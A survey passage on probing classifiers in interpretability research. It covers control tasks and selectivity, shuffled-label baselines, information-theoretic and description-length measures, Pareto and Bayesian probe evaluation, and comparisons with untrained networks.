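Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can learn such a dictionary by training it on a meaningless one. In their control task, each word type (distinct word) gets a random part-of-speech tag and keeps it wherever the word occurs. For example, "run" might always be tagged as a number and "the" as a plural noun. They drew the random tags in roughly the same proportions as the real ones, so that guessing would work about equally well on both tasks.

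A network trained on ordinary text can't have learned these assignments, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. It can do so only for words in its training data, and must guess the rest. The probe's selectivity is then

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model whose activations for each word depend on the whole sentence. The probes learned to assign 45 tags from about 40,000 annotated sentences. A second task was to find each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically, as "ball" depends on "kicked" in "she kicked the ball". The control version of this task randomly gave each word type one of three rules: choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last.

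The second task involves pairs of words, so its simplest probe is bilinear. It scores a pair as $h_j^\top A h_i$, which is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. The MLP probes are small neural networks with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. The table gives accuracies as percentages, and its last column shows selectivity with settings that Hewitt and Liang picked by hand to improve it.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Selectivity after tuning |
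|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| Grammatical head | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| Grammatical head | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 6.2 |
| Grammatical head | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

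On part-of-speech tagging, the MLP with one hidden layer beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP's small gain on the real task may come from its greater capacity. But the linear probe also got 71.2% of the control task's random tags right. It has about 46,000 weights, and a few common words make up much of any text, so it can get many tags right by memorising the ones for those words.

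The case for simple probes is weaker for grammatical heads. The default bilinear probe had a selectivity of only 6.6. Hewitt and Liang report 16.7 in the text, but that figure is for a probe trained with dropout. The MLPs were also 3 to 5 points more accurate on the real task. After tuning, the MLP with two hidden layers was still 1.8 points ahead of the bilinear probe, and Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear function can't extract some of ELMo's information about syntax.

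They also tested which kinds of regularisation make a probe more selective. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked well for parts of speech. The one-layer MLP's accuracy fell by 0.1 points and its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. A penalty on large weights also helped, especially for grammatical heads, but only at certain strengths. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences made the part-of-speech probes more selective, probably because real tags follow patterns that take fewer examples to learn than an arbitrary assignment of tags to words. The same reduction lowered accuracy too much on grammatical heads.

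Dropout, the most popular regularisation method at the time, sets a random share of a probe's inputs and hidden units to zero at each training step. It raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7, well above the 7.9 of the hand-picked setting, but barely improved the selectivity of the MLPs. So regularisation meant to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy may still let a probe memorise words.

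The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". But it often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang guess that the MLP picked up separate signs of a plural and of a proper noun and combined them itself, which the linear probe was less able to do.

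Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. The linear probe was more accurate on parts of speech with ELMo's first layer than with its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the input, which makes words easier to identify, so the probe relies more on word identity there. They left open which layer represents parts of speech better.

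That caution was right, because the second layer's advantage comes entirely from the control task, where accuracy on random tags fell by 6 points between the layers. Accuracy on real tags also fell slightly. The result shows that words are harder to identify from the second layer, but not that parts of speech are easier to read there.

Control accuracy therefore depends on the layer as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives an example with a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other tests had suggested that it learns less by itself than the other probes do. To explain the discrepancy, the paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. If only the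 probe were responsible, it should learn random labels equally well from any activations.

### Rules that control tasks miss

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, described how a probe could learn grammar from a word's neighbours, without memorising word types. ("Linear" here refers to word order.) Many researchers had assumed that a probe can't work out a word's grammatical role from that word's activations alone. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained small MLP probes to identify a word's neighbours from its activations in BERT, choosing from 8,282 words. At the best layer, the probes identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time. Before BERT's first layer, where words have not yet exchanged information, accuracy was at most about 12%. Even for words three places away, accuracy reached 14.7%.

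They called the resulting worry, that a probe may use only the identities of the neighbouring words, the context-only hypothesis. A linear probe could do this too. Suppose the activations linearly encode the identities of a word and the word before it. After "the", the probe can add 2 to the score for "noun" and subtract 2 from the score for "verb", and after "they" it can do the reverse. If "run" itself adds 0 to both scores, the probe can use just these two word identities to label it a noun in "the run" and a verb in "they run", each with a probability of 98%.

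A control task can't reveal this, because its labels depend only on the word itself, so neighbouring words don't help predict them. Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore restricted the probe, training it on between 64 and 4,096 examples to identify the grammatical relation between two words. They reasoned that if a layer encodes grammar, its advantage over the input to BERT's first layer should grow as the probe gets weaker. With up to 1,024 examples, however, probes did better on the input than on BERT's sixth layer. The sixth layer gave better results only with more examples. They suspect that weak probes rely on simple clues, such as the presence of "the", which are clearest in the input.

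The same experiments showed that vector size alone can reverse a comparison between restricted probes. ELMo's word-level input vectors have half as many numbers as those of its later layers, and probes on them always did worse than probes on the first layer. When Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each input vector to a copy of itself, which adds no information, probes on the doubled vectors did better than those on the first layer up to about 2,000 training examples. The final accuracy of the probes on the input stayed at about 73%, compared with 86% for the first layer.

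Kunz and Kuhlmann also suggest why probes for parts of speech tend to do best on early layers and probes for sentence structure on middle ones. In BERT, a word's immediate neighbours are easiest to recover from early layers, and more distant words from middle layers. Parts of speech depend mostly on immediate neighbours, so the pattern could appear even if the layers stored only words. Some researchers had instead taken it to mean that networks analyse a sentence in the order linguists would.

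These results make the context-only hypothesis plausible but don't confirm it. Kunz and Kuhlmann didn't check whether a probe given only the neighbouring words would match the usual scores. Their probes also had a hidden layer, so a linear probe might recover fewer neighbouring words.

Selectivity can be high even for a layer that ignores context. Suppose such a layer represents each word with 50 numbers, and words with the same part of speech have similar vectors, as they tend to in word embeddings. By Cover's count, a linear probe can memorise random two-way labels for about 100 word types. With a vocabulary of 8,000 word types, the probe would fail on most of the control task, but it could do well on the real task because similar words share a label.

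A control task for a video network needs something that recurs in both the training and the test clips, as words do in text. A researcher could assign each background a random speed and test whether the probe can memorise the pairs. This would detect a probe that matches backgrounds to speeds, but not one that computes velocity by subtracting stored positions. The second kind would have the highest possible selectivity, because it would predict real velocities perfectly but fail on the random ones.

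Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks are too unlike language. In real tagging, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag. The best a model can do on such a task is memorise the tags of words it has seen and guess the most common tag for the rest. This description is fair, so control tasks measure memorisation well but other kinds of learning badly. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can describe the labels.

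### Random labels in recent language models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) applied control tasks to 25 language models with up to 8 billion parameters, in six languages. It probed for a word's lexeme (its base form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense or plural). The control task gave each distinct word form a random class.

Linear probes predicted inflection with an accuracy of about 0.9 or more at most depths in every language except Turkish, where it was slightly lower. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6. Accuracy on English lexemes was 0.8–1.0 in the early layers and fell with depth, while selectivity stayed close to zero. As with ELMo, linear probes were on average more selective than MLPs. Li and Subramani concluded that the high early scores for lexemes mostly reflect surface correlations.

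The result for lexemes has a simpler explanation. "Walked" has the lexeme "walk" in practically every sentence, so the real task, like the control task, maps word forms to labels. A probe that can identify the word can learn either mapping, and its selectivity will be near zero even if the layer encodes the word's identity perfectly. When the target is almost a function of the word, low selectivity doesn't show whether the probe memorised the labels or read the information from the layer. Li and Subramani also note that there are far more lexemes than inflections, so the difficulty of the task could account for part of the difference.

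Many recent studies use a simpler check and shuffle the labels among the examples. Barez and colleagues put control-task baselines first in their list of standards for probing research, but they describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, without requiring a word to keep the same label each time it appears. If every example has its own random label, no probe can be expected to beat guessing on new examples, whatever its capacity. A result near chance still shows that neither the fitting procedure nor leaked test data produced the score on the real labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) correctly says that shuffling tests whether the score depends on the match between labels and activations.

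*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) reports that shuffling the labels lowered the probes' AUROC to about 0.5, the score expected from guessing, on models with up to 27 billion parameters. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found a similar drop for probes that predict whether a language model's answer to a medical question is correct. AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.77 with real labels and averaged 0.488 over all layers with shuffled ones. The paper concludes that the probe detects correctness and not "spurious structure". But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any spurious feature correlated with correctness, so the test can't rule out that the probe relies on such a feature. The test does show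 that picking the best layer after the fact inflates AUROC, since the best layers under shuffled labels averaged about 0.56 and one reached 0.62.

The random labels also need to match the frequencies of the real labels. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probed vision-language models for the answers to 191 multiple-choice questions and, as a control, gave each question a random letter from A to D. Selectivity was above 25 points at one position in the models and below 10 at another. The random letters were equally likely, but 71 of the real answers were A. A probe that always answers A would be right 37% of the time on the real task and about 25% on the control task, a selectivity of 12 points with no information from the network. The larger figure is well above that, but the smaller one is consistent with no information from the network.

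A better control preserves the shortcut that the researcher suspects the probe is using. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports results for probes trained to detect whether a language model had memorised a text. With shuffled labels, their accuracy stayed near 0.5. A second baseline measured how well a probe could tell texts apart when they did not differ in whether the model had memorised them. It reached about 0.7 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 in the larger Mistral-7B. A researcher who ran only the shuffled-label control would have attributed the gap between 0.5 and these scores to memorisation.

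*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations, copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning, would help the model answer a question directly. Activations from early steps helped more often, so the probes might have been relying on position. One control gave every position its own random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising positions, just as Hewitt and Liang's probes had to recognise words. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so that position was as informative as before but nothing else in the activations helped predict the label. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases in the main analysis, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their scores.

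## Should a probe be as simple or as powerful as possible?

Some researchers prefer simple probes because, when a probe can do little of the task itself, its success can be credited to the network. Others reply that a weak probe misses information the activations contain, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train. The two sides disagree largely because they are measuring different things.

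Alain and Bengio chose linear probes partly because an image network ends in a linear classifier. But training doesn't directly push most layers towards linear separability, and it may never make the variable a researcher is studying linearly separable in any layer.

### The case for the best available probe

Pimentel and colleagues argue that probing means estimating the mutual information between a label $Y$ and the activations $h$. The probe's expected cross-entropy, $H_q(Y \mid h)$, gives a lower bound on it:

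$$I(Y;h) = \underbrace{H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid h)}_{\text{the probe's estimate}} + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities $q$ are from the true ones $p$. The estimate falls short by exactly this amount, so a better probe gives a closer estimate. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a probe has read the information or "just learned the task", because no probe can predict new labels from activations that carry no information about them. Pimentel and colleagues also question penalising a probe for memorising words, since memorising words is part of how people learn a language.

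They still wanted a baseline. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks change the labels, whereas a control function $c$ changes the activations. It replaces each word's activations with a vector that depends only on which word it is. One version used fastText vectors, which combine vectors for pieces of the word, and another gave each word an arbitrary vector of its own. The gain is the uncertainty that the activations remove beyond what the word alone removes:

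$$\text{gain} = H(Y \mid c(h)) - H(Y \mid h).$$

The researchers estimated how much more information multilingual BERT gives than fastText in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes and kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data. In English, the entropy of the part-of-speech labels was 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the best probe on fastText left 0.39, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. On part-of-speech labels, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, by at most 8.8% of the entropy. On the grammatical relation between a word and its head, which depends more on context, BERT beat fastText in every language, with gains from 1.2% in Turkish to 12.2% in English.

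For Turkish parts of speech, the estimated gain was −4.2%. The true gain can't be negative, because BERT's activations determine the word and so hold at least as much information as the word's fastText vector. The estimate came out negative because it compares two imperfect probes, and the probe on BERT missed more of the information available to it. Even the best of 50 powerful probes failed to extract information that the activations certainly contained. In practice, an estimate of mutual information still depends on how easily a probe can learn from the vectors.

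Pimentel and colleagues admit a different problem with perfect probes. If BERT's activations hold exactly as much information as the sentence, the true gain is how much more the sentence reveals about the label than the word alone does. That gain is a property of Turkish or English, and it would be the same for any other invertible network, trained or not. They conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract information. They don't define ease, but they warn that counting a probe's layers won't measure it, because an MLP with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough.

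### Are the two kinds of control equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the question that Pimentel and colleagues had dismissed. Since

$$H_q(Y \mid h) = H(Y) - I(Y;h) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q),$$

a probe can have a low loss because the activations are informative or because the probe fits them well. This is a sound point about comparisons. If one layer gets a better score than another, it may hold more information, or it may only suit the probe better. The formula doesn't imply that a probe can supply information of its own, so both sides are right about what they are claiming.

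Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. Suppose a researcher measures both by cross-entropy and subtracts the loss on the real task from the loss on the control. For a given layer, either difference has the form

$$\text{constant} + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{real}},$$

where the constant doesn't depend on the probe. Both criteria therefore favour probes that fit the real task well and the control badly. The published proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations. In Hewitt and Liang's task they aren't, because the activations reveal the word and the word determines its random tag. For a given layer this changes only the constant, so the conclusion survives.

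But the two $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}}$ terms measure different failures, one to memorise arbitrary tags and the other to predict real tags from word vectors. Zhu and Rudzicz tested the equivalence on over 10,000 probe configurations with multilingual BERT. The rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They regard this as high agreement, because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of each criterion had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.18 with each other. Correlations this low mean the rankings have little in common, so the experiment is weak evidence that researchers can use the two controls interchangeably.

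### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov measured ease of extraction in bits. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in the shortest possible message. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability $p$, Alice can send that label in $-\log_2 p$ bits. A label with probability ½ takes 1 bit, and one with probability ¼ takes 2.

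Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the message has to cover the cost of the probe as well. The online code does this without sending any weights:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, its starting weights and a training procedure, and they divide the data into blocks.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes.
3. Both train the probe on the labels sent so far. They start from the same weights and use the same data, so they end up with identical probes.
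4. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block, and they repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label.

If the blocks end at examples $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S = n$, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid h_j).$$

For example, suppose Alice has 16 videos of a ball with four equally likely speeds, and compares two layers, A and B:

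| Labels sent | Training examples so far | Layer A: bits per label | Layer A: total | Layer B: bits per label | Layer B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 9–16 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| All | | | 12 | | 16 |

Without a probe, the message would take 32 bits. After eight training examples, both probes give the correct speed a probability of about 0.71, or 0.5 bits per label, so the layers would score the same on an ordinary held-out test. The code for layer A is 4 bits shorter because its probe reached that probability with fewer examples.

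Voita and Titov applied the code to ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's data and an MLP probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's word-level input vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), which would make selectivity negative. The code was still much longer for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173 kilobits). For real tags, it took 96 kilobits at the first layer above the input and 115 at the second, so parts of speech are easier to learn from the first layer. Hewitt and Liang had left this comparison open, and accuracy couldn't settle it because which layer scored higher depended on the probe's random seed.

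The researchers also tried a variational code, in which Alice does send the weights but saves bits by sending unimportant ones less precisely. Training this probe removes units that save fewer bits than they take to send. The probe on the network's first layer started with 1,000 units in each of its two hidden layers. It kept 55 and 35 of them for real tags, but 272 and 260 for random ones. The two codes gave similar lengths, so the labels that a probe could learn from few examples were also the ones it could predict with few units.

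To compare trained and random encoders, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above its word vectors with random matrices. The table gives online codelengths in kilobits, with probe accuracies in brackets.

| Task | Word vectors | First layer, random weights | First layer, trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 (91.3%) | 294 (95.7%) | 192 (97.8%) |
| Type of phrase | 1,149 (75.9%) | 1,081 (77.6%) | 570 (86.4%) |
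| Grammatical relation | 175 (80.9%) | 106 (90.3%) | 74 (94.0%) |
| Type of named entity | 40 (92.3%) | 35 (93.5%) | 27 (95.0%) |
| Semantic role | 381 (81.1%) | 365 (84.4%) | 212 (91.9%) |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 60 (89.9%) | 65 (90.7%) | 51 (92.9%) |
| Relation between two nouns | 15.9 (55.8%) | 11.8 (69.1%) | 8.8 (75.2%) |

The trained weights gave the shortest code on every task, and their advantage was clearer in code length than in accuracy. For parts of speech, they added only 2.1 points of accuracy but shortened the code by 35%. Yet on some tasks, random weights achieved much of the same saving over word vectors. For parts of speech, random weights saved 168 kilobits and trained weights saved 270, while for types of phrase the savings were 68 and 579. Mixing in neighbouring words, even with random weights, seems to provide much of what a probe needs to predict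 a part of speech.

A weakness of description length is that the choice of best layer can depend on how much data the researcher has. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) explained this in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* with a curve of a probe's loss against the number of training examples. A held-out test gives the height of the curve at one point, while description length is the area under it up to the size of the data set. Suppose that from the 17th video on, each label still takes 0.5 bits with layer A but 0.25 with layer B. The codes are then equally long at 32 videos, and with more videos layer B's code is shorter. Whitney and colleagues propose that the researcher choose an acceptable loss in advance, then either count the examples needed to reach it or measure only the part of the area under the curve that lies above that loss. The answer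 then depends on the chosen loss instead of the size of the data set.

### The frontier between accuracy and complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pareto Probing* that a probe should not be chosen for accuracy alone or for simplicity alone. Choosing only for accuracy ends up measuring the information in the sentence itself. A very simple probe can use little beyond the word's identity, so it favours vectors that make that identity most obvious. In their experiments, the simplest probes did best on vectors that gave each word an arbitrary code, which would absurdly imply that those vectors encode more grammar than BERT's do.

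They therefore train many probes on the same activations and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. For example, suppose four probes have complexities of 1, 3, 4 and 10 and accuracies of 70%, 85%, 80% and 90%. The probe with complexity 4 is not optimal, because the probe with complexity 3 is both simpler and more accurate. The other three form the Pareto frontier. The area under the frontier, up to some maximum complexity, gives a single score for the activations, but the researchers recommend always showing the curve with it.

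"Pareto Probing" (Pimentel et al., 2020) measures the complexity of a linear probe by the rank of its weight matrix or by the matrix's nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, and it is smaller for matrices with small weights and low rank. For MLPs, the paper shuffles the labels among the individual words of the training data and measures how many of the shuffled labels the probe can memorise. Unlike selectivity, this measure uses accuracy on the training data.

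On parts of speech, fastText and the arbitrary word codes beat BERT at every nuclear norm in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. The researchers attribute this to the task, because looking up each word's usual tag in a dictionary is already 86% accurate in English, which leaves little for context to add. They then used full dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the head of every word in the sentence. When they measured complexity by memorisation, the area for English was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27), which has a very small training set.

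The choice of task can matter more than the choice of probe. If a variable can almost be read from the input, probing for it won't reveal much about the network, however the probe is scored.

### Bayesian evidence

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, score the activations and the probe as a pair. The probe comes with a prior, which gives the probability of each setting of its weights before it has seen any labels. If $f$ stands for the probe's outputs on the whole data set and $P$ for the choice of architecture and prior, the evidence is

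$$p(y_{1:n} \mid h_{1:n}, P) = \int p(y_{1:n} \mid f)\, p(f \mid h_{1:n}, P)\, df.$$

The evidence is the probability that a probe assigns to the correct labels, averaged over probes drawn from the prior. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no labels. A flexible probe that could produce any of the 1,024 possible labellings with equal probability has an evidence of 1/1,024. A rigid probe that could produce only four labellings, also with equal probability, has an evidence of 1/4 if the correct labelling is one of them and 0 if it isn't. The evidence is therefore highest for a probe that is just flexible enough to produce the correct labels from the given activations.

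Evidence is closely related to description length. By the chain rule of probability,

$$-\log_2 p(y_{1:n} \mid h_{1:n}, P) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid y_{1:i-1}, h_{1:n}, P),$$

which is an online code that sends one label at a time and updates the probe after each. It also shares a weakness that *Pareto Probing* had pointed out in description length: a researcher can favour one kind of probe by choosing the prior. Immer and colleagues respond by searching a wide range of architectures and priors and keeping the highest evidence for each set of activations. Two networks can then each have the probe that suits them best.

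In 28 language tasks, random vectors never did better than those of a trained network. For tasks about words and pairs of words, the best probe for non-random vectors usually had a hidden layer. Linear probes were best on two sentence-level tasks, but the evidence was barely higher than for random vectors, so the probes had probably learned little more than the most common answer. Linear probes could also be too complex, which is a good reason not to assume that a linear probe is simple. On German parts of speech, they overfitted without a strong enough penalty on their weights. When each weight had its own penalty, the best English probes set many weights to almost zero.

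High evidence means that the activations and the probe together suit the task, so it can't show whether the activations or the probe did a particular computation. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) makes the related objection that a single number measures how much bias there is towards a solution but can't test competing explanations of where that bias comes from.

### Changing a network's coordinates

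Suppose one network stores two variables as the activations $a$ and $b$. Another stores them as $a+b$ and $a-b$, and its next layer has different weights so that both networks produce the same output. A probe that reads only one activation can recover $a$ from the first network but not the second. A linear probe can recover $a$ from both, because $a$ is half the sum of the second network's activations.

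Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, asked which families of probes are stable in this way. They start with the last layer, where a network multiplies its activations $h$ by a matrix $\Lambda$ to get its output scores. If a second network, with activations $h_*$ and matrix $\Lambda_*$, always gives the same scores, then $\Lambda_* h_* = \Lambda h$ for every input. If the activations also span all $d$ dimensions and both matrices have rank $d$, then $h_* = Mh$ for some invertible matrix $M$. If the layers also add constants, the activations may differ by a shift too. Lee and Kondor therefore require that replacing $h$ with $Ah + b$ in any probe, for any invertible $A$, give a probe in the same family.

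They also require the family to be shallow, which they define as a finite-dimensional linear space. This means that a fixed-length list of coefficients specifies each probe, and the sum of any two probes is also in the family. They prove that, apart from the family containing only zero, the only families of continuous functions that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds squares and products of activations.

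This is a principled argument for linear probes over probes that read a few chosen activations, but it doesn't determine how powerful a probe should be. An MLP with 100 hidden units is also stable, because its first layer can absorb any change from $h$ to $Ah+b$. The theorem excludes it only because the sum of two such MLPs may need 200 units. The theorem also doesn't determine what degree a polynomial probe should have. On the layer that stored only a ball's velocity, a linear probe for the ball's energy had an $R^2$ of 0, but a quadratic probe would have an $R^2$ of 1. Linear and quadratic probes are both stable, but only the quadratic probe would suggest that the layer encodes kinetic energy.

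One of Lee and Kondor's experiments has the same problem. They probed for whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using the scores of linear probes on each word. In Pythia-410m, a small language model, a quadratic probe built around one product of two linear functions reached an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.755 for a linear probe. But they took the subject and the verb in each pair from different sentences. The network had never processed the two words together, so the probe must have compared them.

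Penalties on large weights complicate the case for linear probes as well. If one network stores a variable at a hundredth of another's scale, its probe needs a weight 100 times as large, and the ridge regression penalty on that weight is 10,000 times as large. The nuclear norm depends on scale too, although rank doesn't. Lee and Kondor's proof of the symmetry covers only the last layer, and they note that middle layers may have different symmetries, which could justify other families of probes.

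### Which question does each measure answer?

| Measure | Question | What the answer also depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Best available probe | How much information about the variable do the activations contain? | Whether training finds a good enough probe |
| Linear probe | How much of the variable can a weighted sum recover? | The penalty on large weights |
| Selectivity | How much better does the probe do on real labels than on arbitrary ones? | The design of the control task |
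| Gain | How much do the activations add to a simpler description of the input? | The choice of that description |
| Description length | How much data, or how large a probe, does it take to learn the labels? | The size of the data set and the code |
| Pareto frontier | How accurate can a probe be at each level of complexity? | The measure of complexity |
| Bayesian evidence | How well do the activations suit the task, given their best probe? | The range of probes and priors |

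Hewitt and Liang advise researchers to prefer selective probes, and Pimentel and colleagues advise them to prefer accurate ones. The two recommendations are compatible because they suit different questions. A researcher testing whether a layer has discarded a variable should use the strongest probe available, because a weak one could miss a variable that is still there. Crediting the network with computing the variable requires a restricted probe, because a strong enough one could compute it from the raw input.

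Researchers still disagree about how to restrict a probe, because no measure of complexity is neutral. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the activations. When that component is a final linear classifier, this gives Alain and Bengio's linear probe. For the layers of a transformer, the researchers used a copy of an attention head, the component that sets how much each word draws on every other word, and trained it to predict which words depend on which. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about this structure, and their probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT. A more restricted probe, which scored each pair of words the same in both directions, extracted 23 bits. These results measure what an attention head could use, but none of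 BERT's own heads produced weights that closely resembled the grammatical structure.

Another option is to report several probes of different sizes. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) used a linear probe and three larger ones to reconstruct the inputs of image-network layers from their outputs. Where a layer compresses its input, larger probes kept recovering more, so no single score measured how much the layer preserves. But in 18 of 20 cases, the linear probe and the largest one gave the same result on whether trained or random weights preserved more of the input.

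## How much of the score would the input or an untrained network give?

Even a simple probe can score well on a network that has learned nothing about the target, because the target may be easy to read from the input or the network's design may make it readable before training. Researchers therefore compare the probe's score with a baseline, which is the score a comparable probe gets without the trained network. The usual baselines are probes on the input and on an untrained network with the same design but random weights. Studies of video generators also probe the noisy video that the generator receives, and studies of fluids and orbits probe the raw physical data.

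### What random weights give a probe

An untrained layer still forms weighted sums of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to them, which gives a linear probe new quantities to combine. For example, no linear probe on the coordinates $a$ and $b$ of a square's corners can label (0,1) and (1,0) "yes" but (0,0) and (1,1) "no". If a layer also supplies $\max(0, a+b-1)$, which is 1 at the corner (1,1) and 0 at the others, the probe can compute

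$$a + b - 2\max(0,\, a+b-1),$$

which is 1 at both "yes" corners and 0 at both "no" corners. A layer with many random units will almost certainly contain some that serve the same purpose. Cover had made the general point in the 1960s: patterns are more likely to be linearly separable after a nonlinear map into a space with more dimensions. In language networks, random weights also mix in neighbouring words, which probably helped the probes on the random version of ELMo.

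*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which parts of a dead salmon's brain seemed to respond to photographs of people, because a standard analysis of the scans didn't correct for testing so many locations at once. The paper describes a similar test on a randomly initialised BERT. A simple probe on the network's average activations for each of 300 film review sentences predicts whether the sentiment is positive or negative with better than chance accuracy. This is probably because random vectors still identify words, so "terrible" and "wonderful" shift the average in different directions. Statistical corrections can remove weak effects of this kind, but they don't help when a score is far above chance and still no better than a random network's.

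### Two early comparisons

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compares trained and untrained LSTMs, which read text one word at a time. The trained LSTMs had learned to predict words, translate, predict neighbouring sentences or reproduce their input. MLP probes with 1,000 hidden units then predicted parts of speech and "supertags", 1,327 labels that describe how a word can combine with the words around it. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of probes trained on all of the probe training sentences and on 1% of them.

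| Source of the prediction | Part of speech, all | Part of speech, 1% | Supertag, all | Supertag, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word's most common tag | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained network, first layer | 93.7 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 60.9 |
| Two-way language model, better layer | 96.9 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |

With all the sentences, the untrained network was only about 3 points behind the language model on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. It beat every network trained to reproduce its input. On supertags it also scored slightly higher than a left-to-right language model trained on 63 million sentences, which scored 84.9%. That model can't use the words that come after the one being tagged, and training didn't make up for this.

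When probes were trained on only 1% of the sentences, the untrained network did worse than looking up each word's most common tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes had been memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their tags, which takes many examples. To test this, they trained probes to identify nearby words, and the untrained network beat every trained one. The trained networks therefore made grammar easier to read but neighbouring words harder to identify. This is evidence against the trained networks' scores coming from neighbouring words alone, a possibility that Kunz and Kuhlmann later raised for BERT.

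The comparison also shows that a difference between layers can exist without training. In most of the trained networks, probes identified parts of speech more accurately from the first layer than from the second, but they also did so in the untrained network, scoring 93.7% on the first layer and 90.5% on the second.

In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) kept trained word vectors and randomised only the encoder that combines them into a sentence vector. They used linear probes on the sentence vectors for ten tasks, including judging sentiment and sorting questions by type. On average, the best random encoder scored 1.7 points below InferSent, an encoder trained on labelled sentence pairs, and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train. The comparison with SkipThought favours the random encoders because SkipThought used older word vectors.

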